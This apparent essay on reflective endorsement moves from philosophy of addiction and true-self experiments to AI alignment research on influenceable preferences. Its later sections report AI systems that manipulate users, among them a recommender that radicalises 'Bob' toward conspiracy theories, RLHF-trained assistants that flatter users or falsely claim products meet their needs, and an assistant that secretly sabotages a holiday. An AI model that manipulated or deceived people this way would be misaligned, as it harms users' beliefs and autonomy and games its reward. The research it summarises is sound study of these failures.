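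Deliberate planning can lead to addiction too. Cowen cites research from the 1980s on North Yemen, where nearly 80% of people regularly chewed qat, a mild stimulant. Fewer than half of the heavy users were unhappy with their habit or wanted to stop, and most Yemenis were proud of the custom. Favoring these users' long-term, considered preferences would mean favoring continued qat use.

Cowen says he relies on argument and anecdote, and his example of Kant is weak. Kant was proud of his discipline and often boasted that in thirty years his servant had never had to wake him twice. If Kant endorsed his rules, Cowen's complaint must rest on a standard of mental health independent of that endorsement. That is a respectable position, but it goes beyond the question of which of a person's endorsements should count.

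Cowen also concedes that the rule-oriented self may need to win in cases of alcohol or hard drug abuse, so he offers little support for the heroin patient's craving. He still thinks any sensible method of combining the two selves' interests would give the impulsive self some weight, though he doesn't propose such a method.

### Rules that favour one self

Several rules are meant to settle these conflicts without judging each case separately. The simplest is to follow the long-run self, meaning the preferences a person has when planning over months or years. This rule rests largely on the argument about attention. Ferreira (2022), in *Which choices merit deference?*, describes an economic model of addiction that applies it. The person alternates between a cold mode, in which they consider every alternative and its consequences, and a hot mode, in which they always take the drug. The model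 treats every choice in the hot mode as a mistake.

The hardest cases for this rule are people who approve of their lapses or regret their plans. A student may be content with her habit of watching television instead of revising. Ferreira also imagines a woman, Norah, who buys standard travel insurance after long deliberation. She is then unsettled by how responsible she feels for the choice and wishes she had bought the premium policy. Her deliberation was sound, but it is no longer a good guide to what she thinks is best for her.

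Another rule is to follow the self that will live with the outcome. Schelling points out that people usually do this without thinking. Someone who books a skiing holiday in summer wants to choose by the preferences he will have in winter. The rule also gives some weight to Ahab's complaint, because he has to feel the iron.

But a person usually lives with an outcome in more than one state. Ahab suffers for an hour and then has the rest of his life. If the heroin patient gets no heroin tonight, he has to bear that while he craves it, and if he does get it, he will live with the consequences when he is calm. The outcome can also change how the person judges it, as it does for an addict who comes to welcome his craving or for the parents L. A. Paul discusses.

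### Rules that start from choices

Economists often prefer a rule that doesn't require them to decide which self is rational. Bernheim and Rangel, in *Beyond revealed preference*, propose that an option x is better for a person than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. In their notation,

x P* y if and only if, in every situation that offers both, the person does not choose y

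A situation here includes both the options and the circumstances of the choice, such as the description of each option or which one is the default. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* justifies this approach on the grounds that it respects choice directly, without assumptions about a person's underlying goals that may be impossible to verify. Bernheim and Rangel show that, under weak assumptions, the resulting ranking is never circular, and that no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice.

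The rule often gives no answer. If someone chooses an apple a week in advance and a chocolate bar on the day, the rule ranks neither snack above the other. More observations make this worse, because a single exception removes a ranking. Bernheim and Rangel would therefore let an economist use other evidence to leave out suspect choices. But an economist who leaves out choices made while craving is again favouring the cold state, and needs an argument for doing so.

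A worse problem arises when people consistently do what they wish they didn't. Norah, in another of Ferreira's examples, always smokes but wants to quit. Her choices never conflict, so under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, smoking counts as better for her. The same would be true of an unwilling addict who always gave in.

Ferreira proposes counting only confirmed choices, those the person would now want themselves to repeat in the same circumstances. To identify them, an observer judging the person's welfare asks what they would now want themselves to choose in those circumstances (a meta-choice). Suppose Norah chose an apple in advance and a chocolate bar on the day, and now says she would want herself to choose the chocolate both times. By Ferreira's rule, the chocolate is better for her now. If she also chose pork for years and then gave it up because of animal suffering, the rule ignores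 her earlier choices, but under Bernheim and Rangel's rule they would still cancel out her recent ones.

Ferreira argues that confirmed choices are a better guide to the preferences people consider good for themselves and to their well-being, which includes living by their own values and avoiding regret. He adds that respecting a person's sovereignty means respecting the choices they want others to respect. This rule comes closest to reflective endorsement, and Ferreira describes meta-choices as an observable measure of second-order desires. But the rule still starts from what people have done, so if Norah has only ever smoked and says she wants to quit, Ferreira draws no conclusion about whether smoking or quitting is better for her. He would leave smoking legal and offer free consultations to smokers who want to stop.

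The hardest case for Ferreira's rule is a meta-choice that depends on a passing state. Norah loved the theatre last Wednesday, but a friend asks her about going again the day after she has been drinking heavily, and she says no. Her answer may be right for today but wrong for next week. Ferreira accepts this, because his rule concerns only the time when someone asks. For harder decisions, he recommends creating conditions in which people's answers are honest, informed, reflective and unaffected by trivial changes of context. He doesn't list calmness among these conditions, and adding it would bring back the rule that favours the cold state.

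### Adding up the selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), treats a person whose values change as something like a group whose members disagree. He proposes that the person should combine the values of their past, present and future selves in a weighted sum:

V(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

Here uᵢ(x) is how much self i values option x, and wᵢ is the weight that self receives. This rule is attractive because it doesn't require letting one self decide alone, and a strong preference can outweigh several weak ones.

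Suppose the heroin patient is deciding whether to let his sister keep all his money for the next month, so that he can't buy the drug. For simplicity, count only the selves of that month. On each of the 26 calm days he values abstinence 10 points more than using, and on each of the four craving days he values using c points more than abstinence. With equal weights, abstinence wins if

26 × 10 > 4 × c

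or in other words if c is less than 65. A craving would have to be more than six and a half times as strong as a calm preference to change the result. If he gave the craving selves double weight, because they are the ones who would suffer that night, the threshold would fall to 32.5.

The numbers are invented and would be hard to replace with real ones. Adding them requires a common scale for the two states, and Schelling doubts that one exists even within a single person. He also says there is "no agreed weighting system" for combining alternating preferences. The prices patients put on a dose in each state don't solve this, because a dollar may also matter less to a person who is craving.

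Past selves pose a different problem. A man who abandoned racist views at thirty probably shouldn't give his earlier values any weight, but the Russian nobleman's wife thinks her husband's earlier values deserve a lot. The formula allows either weighting, so something outside it has to justify the difference.

### Where the verdicts part

| Rule | Verdict for the heroin patient | What would change it |
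|---|---|---|
| Long-run self | Abstain | A settled, long-term wish to use heroin |
| Self that lives with the outcome | Abstain, if later consequences outweigh tonight's relief | Becoming a willing addict |
| Bernheim and Rangel, counting every choice | None | Leaving out choices made while craving, after which abstaining is better |
| Ferreira | Abstain, if someone asks on a calm day | Asking during a craving |
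| Pettigrew | Abstain, with equal weights and moderate cravings | Stronger cravings or different weights |

On a calm day, every rule favours abstinence except Bernheim and Rangel's, which gives no verdict. It would still give none if the patient had taken heroin on only one day in a thousand, or refused it on only one. The rules differ much more about what to do when he is craving and asks his sister for his money.

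She should refuse if his long-run self decides the matter. On Ferreira's view, she has to ask him about his past choices. If he disapproves of using even now, his refusals are the confirmed choices and she should keep the money. If he thinks refusing was right on calm days and using is right tonight, he confirms both, and heroin is neither better nor worse for him than abstinence. Heroin is better for him only if he now thinks his past refusals were mistakes. Levy's account of addicts who find an excuse for tonight suggests that confirming both may be common.

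The law mostly avoids the question by following the person's current wishes. Schelling noted in 1982 that an American could check into a weight-loss clinic but could not legally authorise it to hold him when he asked to leave. The law does sometimes impose a delay, for instance by issuing marriage licences only during the day, which stops people from acting on a brief impulse but not a lasting one. Ferreira's argument supports letting people cancel afterwards, such as within three days of buying from a door-to-door salesman, but not making them wait beforehand. A right to cancel works for an insurance policy but not for a dose of heroin, which the patient can't undo.

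### How observers choose sides

Suppose a man brought up to think dancing is frivolous refuses to dance on 26 evenings of the month but wants to on the other four, when a band is playing and he gets carried away. On those four evenings he thinks dancing is the right thing to do. His endorsements have the same structure as the heroin patient's, and since none of the rules is specific to heroin, each should give the same result in both cases. Yet many people who side with the patient's calm state would hope that this man dances.

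Experiments on the "true self" suggest why. In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe asked people about characters who had changed, such as a neglectful father who became a loving one. People tended to attribute changes for the better to the character's true self and changes for the worse to surface influences. In a second study, liberals were more likely than conservatives to see the true self in a change that fitted liberal values, and conservatives were more likely than liberals to see it in a change that fitted conservative values.

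Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans. They registered their analysis plan in advance and found both results again. The table shows partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of variation in people's answers that an effect explains, after setting aside the variation explained by other effects.

| Effect on judgements of the true self | Original | Replication |
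|---|---|---|
| Better or worse change, forced choice | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Better or worse change, rating scale | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Match between the change and the observer's politics | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The first effect shrank but is still large. The political effect is much larger than in the original study, which had only 201 participants and could not measure it precisely.

These two studies were about people who changed. Newman, Bloom and Knobe's third study, which Lee and Feldman did not repeat, was about people whose reflection conflicts with their desires. As Newman, De Freitas and Knobe describe it, some participants read about a man who felt a strong distaste for homosexuality but concluded on reflection that it was perfectly acceptable. Others read about a man who wanted to sleep with men but concluded on reflection that it was wrong. Liberals tended to count only the belief that homosexuality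 was acceptable as part of the man's true self, while conservatives tended to count only the belief that it was wrong. If participants had identified the true self with reflection, both groups would have counted both beliefs.

Participants in another experiment judged Jim similarly. They tended to say that he valued racial equality, even though he wished he could stop feeling drawn to it. When the man in the story instead believed in equality but felt drawn to discrimination, they tended to say that he did not value discrimination.

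*Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* (Knobe, 2024) discusses a heroin addict who rejects her own craving. Philosophers usually say that the craving seems to fall outside her true self because she rejects it. But in the reversed case, a woman is averse to heroin and wishes she weren't, and people don't see her aversion as outside her true self. Knobe concludes that the addict's craving seems to fall outside her true self because heroin is bad, not because she rejects the craving.

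To remove the effect of people's values, Knobe describes a student who is drawn to one subject but thinks, whenever she reflects, that she ought to study another. She stays up at night reading about the first and considers this a big mistake. Knobe says most people locate her true self in the urge, not in her considered view. If so, reflective endorsement may even count against a desire's authenticity when nothing else affects the judgment. He gives no figures for this case, and choosing a subject may be an unusual example, since people often think students should follow their enthusiasms.

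Observers also see addiction as a departure from the person's earlier self. In the first of six studies in *Addiction, Identity, Morality* (Earp, Skorburg and colleagues, 2019), 235 Americans read about a man who either became addicted to drugs or recovered, and rated how much he had changed on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 74 for addiction and 65 for recovery, so participants didn't see recovery simply as a return to who he was. The later studies suggested that people thought addiction had changed him mainly because they saw a decline in his moral character.

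All of these experiments measured observers' beliefs about someone else's true self, not what that person endorsed or whose wishes the observers would follow. In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021) studied decisions directly by having some people decide which options others could choose from. Each option was a set of payments on various dates. The people setting the options often removed impatient ones, such as a smaller payment sooner, even though they could have given advice instead. They believed that removing these options would benefit the people choosing.

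In a laboratory experiment by Ambuehl and colleagues, participants removed impatient options from other people's choices even when every payment was delayed, so that nobody could be tempted by immediate money. The results fitted better with people trying to bring others' choices into line with their own aspirations than with people removing options they wished they could resist themselves. Their choices in the laboratory also predicted which real paternalistic policies they supported.

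### Bad intuitions or bad rules?

These findings weaken one kind of support for the cold state. Writers who defend it usually discuss heroin, cigarettes, drunkenness and suicide, where the hot desire is for something most readers already think is bad. Agreement about such cases is poor evidence that calmness gives a preference authority, because readers might side with the same preference even if the person held it in the hot state. Cases like Jim's are more informative. Someone who would follow Jim's feelings but overrule the addict's craving is judging what each man wants rather than his emotional state.

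The argument about attention does not depend on those intuitions. If a craving patient forgets his daughter, that is a reason to doubt his verdict, whatever an observer thinks of heroin. The basic form of Bernheim and Rangel's rule does not depend on them either, since applying it requires only a record of choices. The experiments also do not show that it is wrong to consider what is good. Someone might reasonably hold that heroin ruins lives and that the patient's sister should refuse him for that reason. She would then be acting on her own judgement of his interests, and she should not describe her refusal as respect for his true self.

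The findings are more damaging to how people apply the rules, because every rule that settles the heroin patient's case requires somebody to decide something further, whether that is how long the long run is, which consequences count as the outcome, which choices are suspect, when to ask for a meta-choice or how much weight each self gets. An observer who dislikes heroin can, without noticing, make each decision in a way that favours abstinence. Observers could guard against this by making these decisions before they know what the person wants, or by checking that the same decisions give acceptable results for the man who wants to dance.

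The patient could also decide in advance how his sister should treat his requests, and tell her. But he would have to decide in some state, and he might give his cravings less weight on a calm day than while craving. If he gave her the same instructions in both states, she would have a much better reason to follow them.

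## What happens when an AI serves one state's preferences?

An AI assistant can face the same decision as the heroin patient's sister. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food.

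Alice's original instruction is a commitment device, and obeying the new one would defeat its purpose. But the assistant has seen only her two requests, and these don't show what she endorses. She may still think she ought to eat well and be giving in to a craving, or she may have decided that her old rule was too strict. Asking her would help, although an answer she gives while hungry may change after she eats.

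The sister gains nothing by changing what her brother wants, but an assistant's training can reward it for changing what its user wants. In a second version of the example, developers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and approves of the assistant's influence, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

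### A model in which the person can change

Researchers usually describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the actions open to the AI, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace the fixed reward function with one that depends on the person's cognitive state, θ. This covers anything about the person at a given moment that affects how they evaluate outcomes, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The resulting dynamic reward model (DR-MDP) has five parts:

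- S, the possible states of the outside world
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person
- A, the actions open to the AI
- T, the probability that an action a turns world state s and cognitive state θ into s′ and θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the value that a person in cognitive state θ puts on the step from s to s′ by way of action a

The AI's actions can therefore change the person as well as the world. A person in one cognitive state can also evaluate what happens while they are in another, as Alice does when she plans for her future cravings.

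A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. In symbols, there is no π that, for every θ in Θ, maximises

E_π[R_θ(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ(s₁, a₁, s₂) + …]

where E_π is the expected total when the AI follows π.

Whether R_θ measures endorsement depends on how developers obtain it. Carroll and colleagues define it as the best available learning technique's estimate of how the person would currently evaluate each step. An estimate based on clicks measures choices, while one based on the person's considered judgements comes closer to measuring endorsement. The model also does not explicitly represent a person's wishes about how their own preferences should change. The person can only give a low value to actions that would change their preferences.

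### When it pays to change Bob

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with Bob, who has two possible cognitive states, natural and influenced. At each step, the AI either shows him conspiracy theories or does nothing. Showing him conspiracy theories puts or keeps him in the influenced state, in which he is a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob values each step at +10 if the AI does nothing and −100 if it shows him conspiracy theories, even for steps when he is already a conspiracy theorist. Influenced Bob values being shown conspiracy theories at +100 and being left alone at −100. The two Bobs disagree about the best policy, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

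Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the AI maximises real-time reward, which means that Bob evaluates each step from the cognitive state he is in when it begins. The first act of influence scores −100, because natural Bob evaluates it. Influenced Bob evaluates all the later ones, which score +100 each. Over H steps, the totals are

influencing throughout = −100 + 100 × (H − 1)

doing nothing throughout = 10 × H

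| Steps | Doing nothing | Influencing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

The AI does better to leave Bob alone if the interaction lasts one or two steps, but to turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it lasts three or more. His original objection counts only once, because he no longer holds it after the first step.

The figure of −100 may understate how much Bob minds being influenced, but a long enough interaction would outweigh any fixed number. If he valued the first act of influence at −1,000, for example, changing him would produce a higher total only from the thirteenth step. Carroll and colleagues consider letting Bob's objection grow with the length of the interaction, but they point out that influenced Bob could then raise his own numbers in response, and so on without end.

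Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time come close to this objective, since each click reflects the user's state at that moment. The example shows that such a system can have an incentive to change its users, but not how often real systems change them.

### Other evaluations an AI could maximise

Real-time reward is one of eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare. Another of their examples, adapted from Parfit, shows further differences between the objectives. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it. An AI could motivate him to start, but once he became a poet, he would hate it.

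In the table, R(t, θ) is the value that a person in cognitive state θ puts on step t, and θₜ is the person's state at that step. Bob starts in his natural state and the interaction is long.

| Objective | What the AI maximises | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Sum of R(t, θₜ) | Influences him | Leaves him alone |
| Final | Sum of R(t, θ_H), where θ_H is the last state | Influences him | Encourages him |
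| Initial | Sum of R(t, θ₀), where θ₀ is the starting state | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Natural shifts | Sum of R(t, θ), averaged over the states the person would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Constrained real-time | Sum of R(t, θₜ), provided θ develops as it would have without the AI | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | R(t, θₜ) for the current step only | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
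| Privileged | Sum of R(t, θ*), where θ* is a state the developer chooses | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | No sum; every state must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Final reward is based on the idea that people judge best in retrospect, but it gives the AI the strongest incentive to change people. In Bob's case, a single step is enough. After the AI shows him a conspiracy theory, influenced Bob values that step at +100, whereas natural Bob would have given the AI +10 for doing nothing. With Derek, the best policy is to encourage him until the last step and then stop, so that his ambitious self judges the life he hated living. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles this objective. People rate an answer after reading it, so an AI can earn a higher rating by flattering them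 or hiding information.

Under initial reward, the AI is scored by the preferences the person had at the start, so changing the person doesn't change how it is scored. However, this method can lock a preference in. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI starts working for him, so it shows him conspiracy theories at every step. If he recovers and wants it to stop, his new view has no effect on the total reward, and the AI turns him back into a conspiracy theorist. Asking Bob for his preferences again from time to time may not help, because after being influenced he will ask for more of the same. A therapy chatbot that learned its reward function from a patient who approved of his unhealthy thought patterns could similarly keep encouraging them after he might have begun to question them.

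Optimizing for initial reward can also change a person, as in Derek's case. When he is ambitious, Derek puts a high value on being a poet, so the AI encourages him, and he becomes someone who values each step of that life at −10.

Natural-shifts reward uses the evaluations a person would have reached without the AI, so it doesn't hold them to their starting preferences. But Derek would have remained ambitious without the AI, so this reward still makes him miserable. It also leaves out any values a person could develop only with the AI's help.

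Constrained real-time reward forbids the AI from changing how the person's cognitive states develop. This rules out manipulation, but also much of what people want from a tutor or therapist. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues consider, it leaves the AI nothing to do.

Myopic reward stops the AI from planning beyond the current step. Natural Bob is safe, since a reward of −100 is worse than +10, but if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep him one. Looking only one step ahead can also create new problems. Clickbait pleases readers when they click but later makes them trust the recommendations less, and only a system with a longer horizon would take that loss into account. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

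Privileged reward works well if the developer chooses the right cognitive state, but philosophers have proposed conflicting rules for which state should count. Even a reasonable choice may go wrong, because an AI that serves Derek's ambitious state will lead him out of that state and into a life he hates.

### Acting only when every state agrees

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, short for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability, to avoid choosing between cognitive states. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

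EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction), for every θ in Θ

where EU_θ is the expected total according to cognitive state θ. Among the policies that pass, the AI must pick one that it could not improve for one state without making it worse for another.

Showing Bob a single conspiracy theory lowers natural Bob's total by 110, so every policy that includes one fails. Inaction is the standard of comparison, so it always passes, and in Bob's case it is the only policy that does. This result is not neutral between the two Bobs, because influenced Bob values being left alone at −100 a step. His objection has no effect because inaction is only compared with itself.

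The same reasoning would stop an AI from giving welcome help. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she is energised, she wants nudges, even when she is tired and won't want them. Carroll and colleagues gave Diana's example the same mathematical structure and numbers as Bob's. An objective that maximises real-time reward will therefore nudge Diana and radicalise Bob, while ParetoUD will do neither. Someone who thinks the AI should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone must be relying on something the model leaves out, perhaps that conspiracy theories are false or that exercise is good for her.

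ParetoUD doesn't always recommend inaction. In another example, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. The AI can make him anxious about dehydration. He then aims for three units and drinks two, because he always falls one short of his target. In each of his possible cognitive states, he would rate this above inaction because he drinks more. But the value he puts on his own situation falls from −1 to −5 per step, because he now worries about his water intake and still misses his target. So even if a person would rate a policy above inaction in every cognitive state, the policy may not leave them more satisfied.

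### Approval at the end

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, consider ParetoUD too cautious to be practical, because AI systems inevitably influence the people who use them. They would let an AI pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only within certain limits. One of these is a reflective endorsement constraint,

D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

τ is everything that happens up to time T, including changes in the person. θ_T is the person's preference state at that time. D_refl measures how dissatisfied they are when they look back from that state, and is high if they would have preferred an available alternative. ε_refl is the most dissatisfaction the developer will tolerate.

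This would stop Alice's assistant from ordering a meal that she would seriously regret. However, the answer depends on T, because Alice might approve of the meal when she finishes it and regret it at her next medical check-up. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this and mention that a developer could require endorsement over a period instead of at a single moment.

A more serious objection is that the AI may have helped to form the state from which the person judges it. Suppose an AI shows Bob conspiracy theories for ten steps. Looking back, influenced Bob gives those steps a total of +1,000, the highest score he could give, so he would change nothing and D_refl is zero. If the AI instead leaves him alone for ten steps, natural Bob gives them his own highest score, +100, and D_refl is again zero. The constraint allows both policies, so it does not protect Bob by itself.

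Kanwal and Tran have a partial answer in another of their constraints, bounded influence. At each time t, the developer measures the distance between the person's expected preference state with the AI and with some baseline policy:

Δ(t) = distance between the expected θₜ with the AI and the expected θₜ with the baseline

The sum of these distances must stay within a budget, and each distance must stay below a maximum. Although described as a limit on the speed of change, the maximum limits how far the person can be from the baseline at any moment, so even a slow drift would eventually reach it. If the baseline is leaving Bob alone, a tight enough limit prevents the AI from turning him into a conspiracy theorist.

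It would also rule out nudging Diana, unless the developer chose a different baseline for her, such as a human trainer. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as a baseline for education, and concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction. But choosing a baseline means deciding in advance how much influence of each kind is acceptable.

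Their requirement that an AI must not increase the factual errors behind people's preferences separates Bob from Diana more directly, since Diana doesn't need to believe anything false to exercise. It would also stop Alice's assistant from telling her that fast food is harmless. But the assistant could still get her to stop minding risks that she fully understands. A further constraint, on conflict between a person's short-term wants and deeper values, might even favour this, because Alice would have less inner conflict if she no longer cared about her health.

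The endorsement constraint alone fails against this objection, but the full set of constraints might withstand it in many cases. That would depend on the baselines, limits and measures of distance, which Kanwal and Tran do not specify.

### Serving someone in conflict with themselves

Alice made her two requests at different times. *The self-unalignment problem*, an online essay, argues that people also want conflicting things at a single moment, and that plans for aligning AI with a person usually overlook this. It models a person as a set of parts with different goals but a shared picture of the world, and a process that turns what the parts want into action. "What the person wants" could then mean either the output of this process or what the parts want.

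An AI that serves the decisions a person actually makes (the output) will neglect some of the things that person cares about (the parts). Suppose a woman asks her assistant to help her be more productive at work. She also cares about friends, family, sport and art, and the AI could grant her request by making her care less about them. An AI that serves the parts may instead override the person's decisions. Suppose a man asks for help choosing a holiday with his partner. The AI calculates that after years of reflection he would decide to leave the relationship, so it books somewhere horrible to make them quarrel and break up.

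In both cases, the AI does something the user would be shocked to discover. The assistant could avoid much of the trouble by telling the woman what she might lose if it did as she asked, or by simply giving the man the holiday he asked for. But this wouldn't settle what it should do if the woman replied that she sometimes wished she cared less about her friends. *The self-unalignment problem* argues that appealing to people's preferences about their own preferences only moves the conflict up a level, since several combinations of wants and higher-order wants may each be stable. Watson made a similar objection to Frankfurt. *The self-unalignment problem* infers that almost any behaviour could count as aligned if developers have no explicit account of how their system deals with inner conflict.

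One explicit method would treat a person's conflicting states like members of a group. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) describes an AI assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten restaurants, the developers count how often each friend has been to the kind they like. They then multiply the counts, treating each friend at each time as a separate individual. If any count is zero, the product is zero, so the assistant can't neglect anyone without scoring zero.

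If we apply this rule to ten of Alice's meals, nine healthy meals and one of fast food score 9 × 1 = 9, while five of each score 5 × 5 = 25. The rule would give her fast food half the time, which neither of her requests called for. It also doesn't prevent the AI from changing her tastes. Klassen and colleagues point out that less diverse preferences may be easier to satisfy, which could give an AI an incentive to manipulate people.

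### What users click on and what they want to see

Social media feeds provide some evidence about real systems, because they mostly learn from what people click on, watch and reply to. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested Twitter's feed with 806 US users in February 2023. The study collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

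That question is about approval, so an answer to it is closer to endorsement than a click is. But people answered it immediately after reading each tweet, and had to judge around twenty tweets.

The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and one of 0.5 is moderate.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
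| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that its algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm shows people what they engage with but not what they say they want. Their results support this for political tweets, but not for tweets in general, where participants slightly preferred the algorithm's selection.

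The researchers also simulated a feed that ranked each person's tweets by their stated wishes and kept the top ten. It contained less anger and less partisan content than the algorithm's feed, but almost all of the drop in partisan content came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side also fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The simulated feed drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of which the algorithm had selected, so a larger pool might give better results. Still, the result suggests people may approve of one-sided content even when they stop to consider it.

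### Feedback before and after the outcome

If people approve of an answer too early, developers could wait to ask them until they know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with AI shopping assistants in *RLHS*. In ordinary training from human feedback, a customer who rates the assistant's advice at the end of a conversation has to guess whether the product will suit them, so the assistant can raise its rating by making them too optimistic. In the alternative method, the customer gives a rating only after an AI model has simulated what they buy and how it turns out. The assistant's claims don't affect whether the simulated product meets the customer's needs, so it gains less by exaggerating.

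An AI model also played the customers in the main experiments. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a choice of three products whose features only the assistant could see. For each type of advice, Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons for training and tested the assistants on 1,200 new cases. They scored each outcome as follows:

- buying nothing = 0
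- buying a product that fails the requirement = −1
- buying a suitable product = lowest price of a suitable product / price paid

A customer who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable television cost $400 would score 0.8.

As training on immediate ratings continued, customers' satisfaction rose while their outcomes got steadily worse, until the average score was negative, meaning that on average they would have done better to buy nothing. One assistant told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Training on hindsight ratings improved both satisfaction and outcomes, and the assistant told the customer that none of the televisions met the requirement. Liang and colleagues found similar patterns for restaurant recommendations and course advice. In their online study, human participants were more satisfied and got better outcomes with the assistants trained on hindsight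 ratings.

Hindsight is a good remedy for false expectations. It told these customers whether they had got the television they already wanted. But it may hide the effects of an AI that changes what people value, and later feedback could make the problem worse. If a developer waited to ask Bob until he had become a conspiracy theorist, he would give the AI top marks, which is how final reward fails.

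### Approval and regret in conversations with Claude

Both problems may occur in real conversations with AI assistants. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models classified and summarised the conversations. On a test set, over 95% of the main classifier's ratings were within one severity level of a human's.

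The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, looked for situations in which Claude might weaken a person's grip on reality or on their own values. They distinguished three kinds:

- reality distortion, in which the assistant might lead the user to false beliefs
- value judgement distortion, in which the user hands moral judgements over to it
- action distortion, in which the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values

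For example, some users asked what to say at every stage of a romance, and Claude wrote complete messages for them and told them how long to wait before sending each one.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. When moderate cases are included, at least one of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software. These figures measure the potential for harm, because it is seldom possible to tell from a single conversation what a person values or does next.

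To find out whether users approved of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs up than average. This doesn't show that the distortion itself pleased users, because nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Ratings also come only from users who choose to give them. Still, these users did not seem to notice or mind the problem at the time.

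Ratings differed more when there were signs that a distortion had actually occurred. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and then came back to say "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Interactions in which users had apparently acted or made value judgements against their own values received far fewer thumbs up than average. This finding is partly circular, because the researchers often identified such cases by the user's expressions of regret, and people who have just complained are unlikely to rate the conversation highly.

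The opposite result for false beliefs is more informative. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs because of the conversation gave more thumbs up than average. Some had accepted elaborate conspiracy theories and thanked Claude for opening their eyes, and most of those who acted on such beliefs continued to express them rather than regret. They resemble influenced Bob, except that many had brought their suspicions to Claude, which then confirmed them. Waiting for them to regret the conversation might not work, since they would first have to discover that they were wrong.

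Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, the kind of reward model that developers use in training. They had Claude generate 3,600 conversations in which the user's last message invited a disempowering answer, for instance by asking what to do, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude then wrote 32 answers to each, and the preference model picked the best answer from larger and larger samples of these. If it favoured disempowering answers, it should have picked them more often as the samples grew, but their share hardly changed in either direction. The preference model therefore neither shared the bias in users' ratings nor corrected for it.

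### What developers tell their assistants to do

Developers also train assistants on written standards, which can require more than immediate approval. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that it can be fine for people to rely on the assistant, but that it matters whether they would, on reflection, endorse doing so. For instance, one person who asks for help with code may not want to learn programming, while another may want to improve. The constitution also warns Claude that something has probably gone wrong if it is influencing a person in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, tells its models to help users and not merely flatter them.

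The disclosure test rules out some of the hardest examples. An assistant would fail it by secretly soothing Alice's worries to keep her satisfied, or by booking a horrible holiday to end a relationship. The test wouldn't necessarily stop an assistant from openly confirming a conspiracy theory that it had come to treat as true.

Endorsement on reflection is harder to apply as a standard because the assistant usually has to guess what the user would say if asked, with no instruction about when to imagine asking. A man who lets Claude write his messages to a woman he has just met may be happy with them that evening but feel the next morning that they weren't really his. To learn how often this happens, Anthropic would have to ask the same users at both times. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviewing users and following them across several conversations, and suggest that assistants could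 occasionally check in with them.

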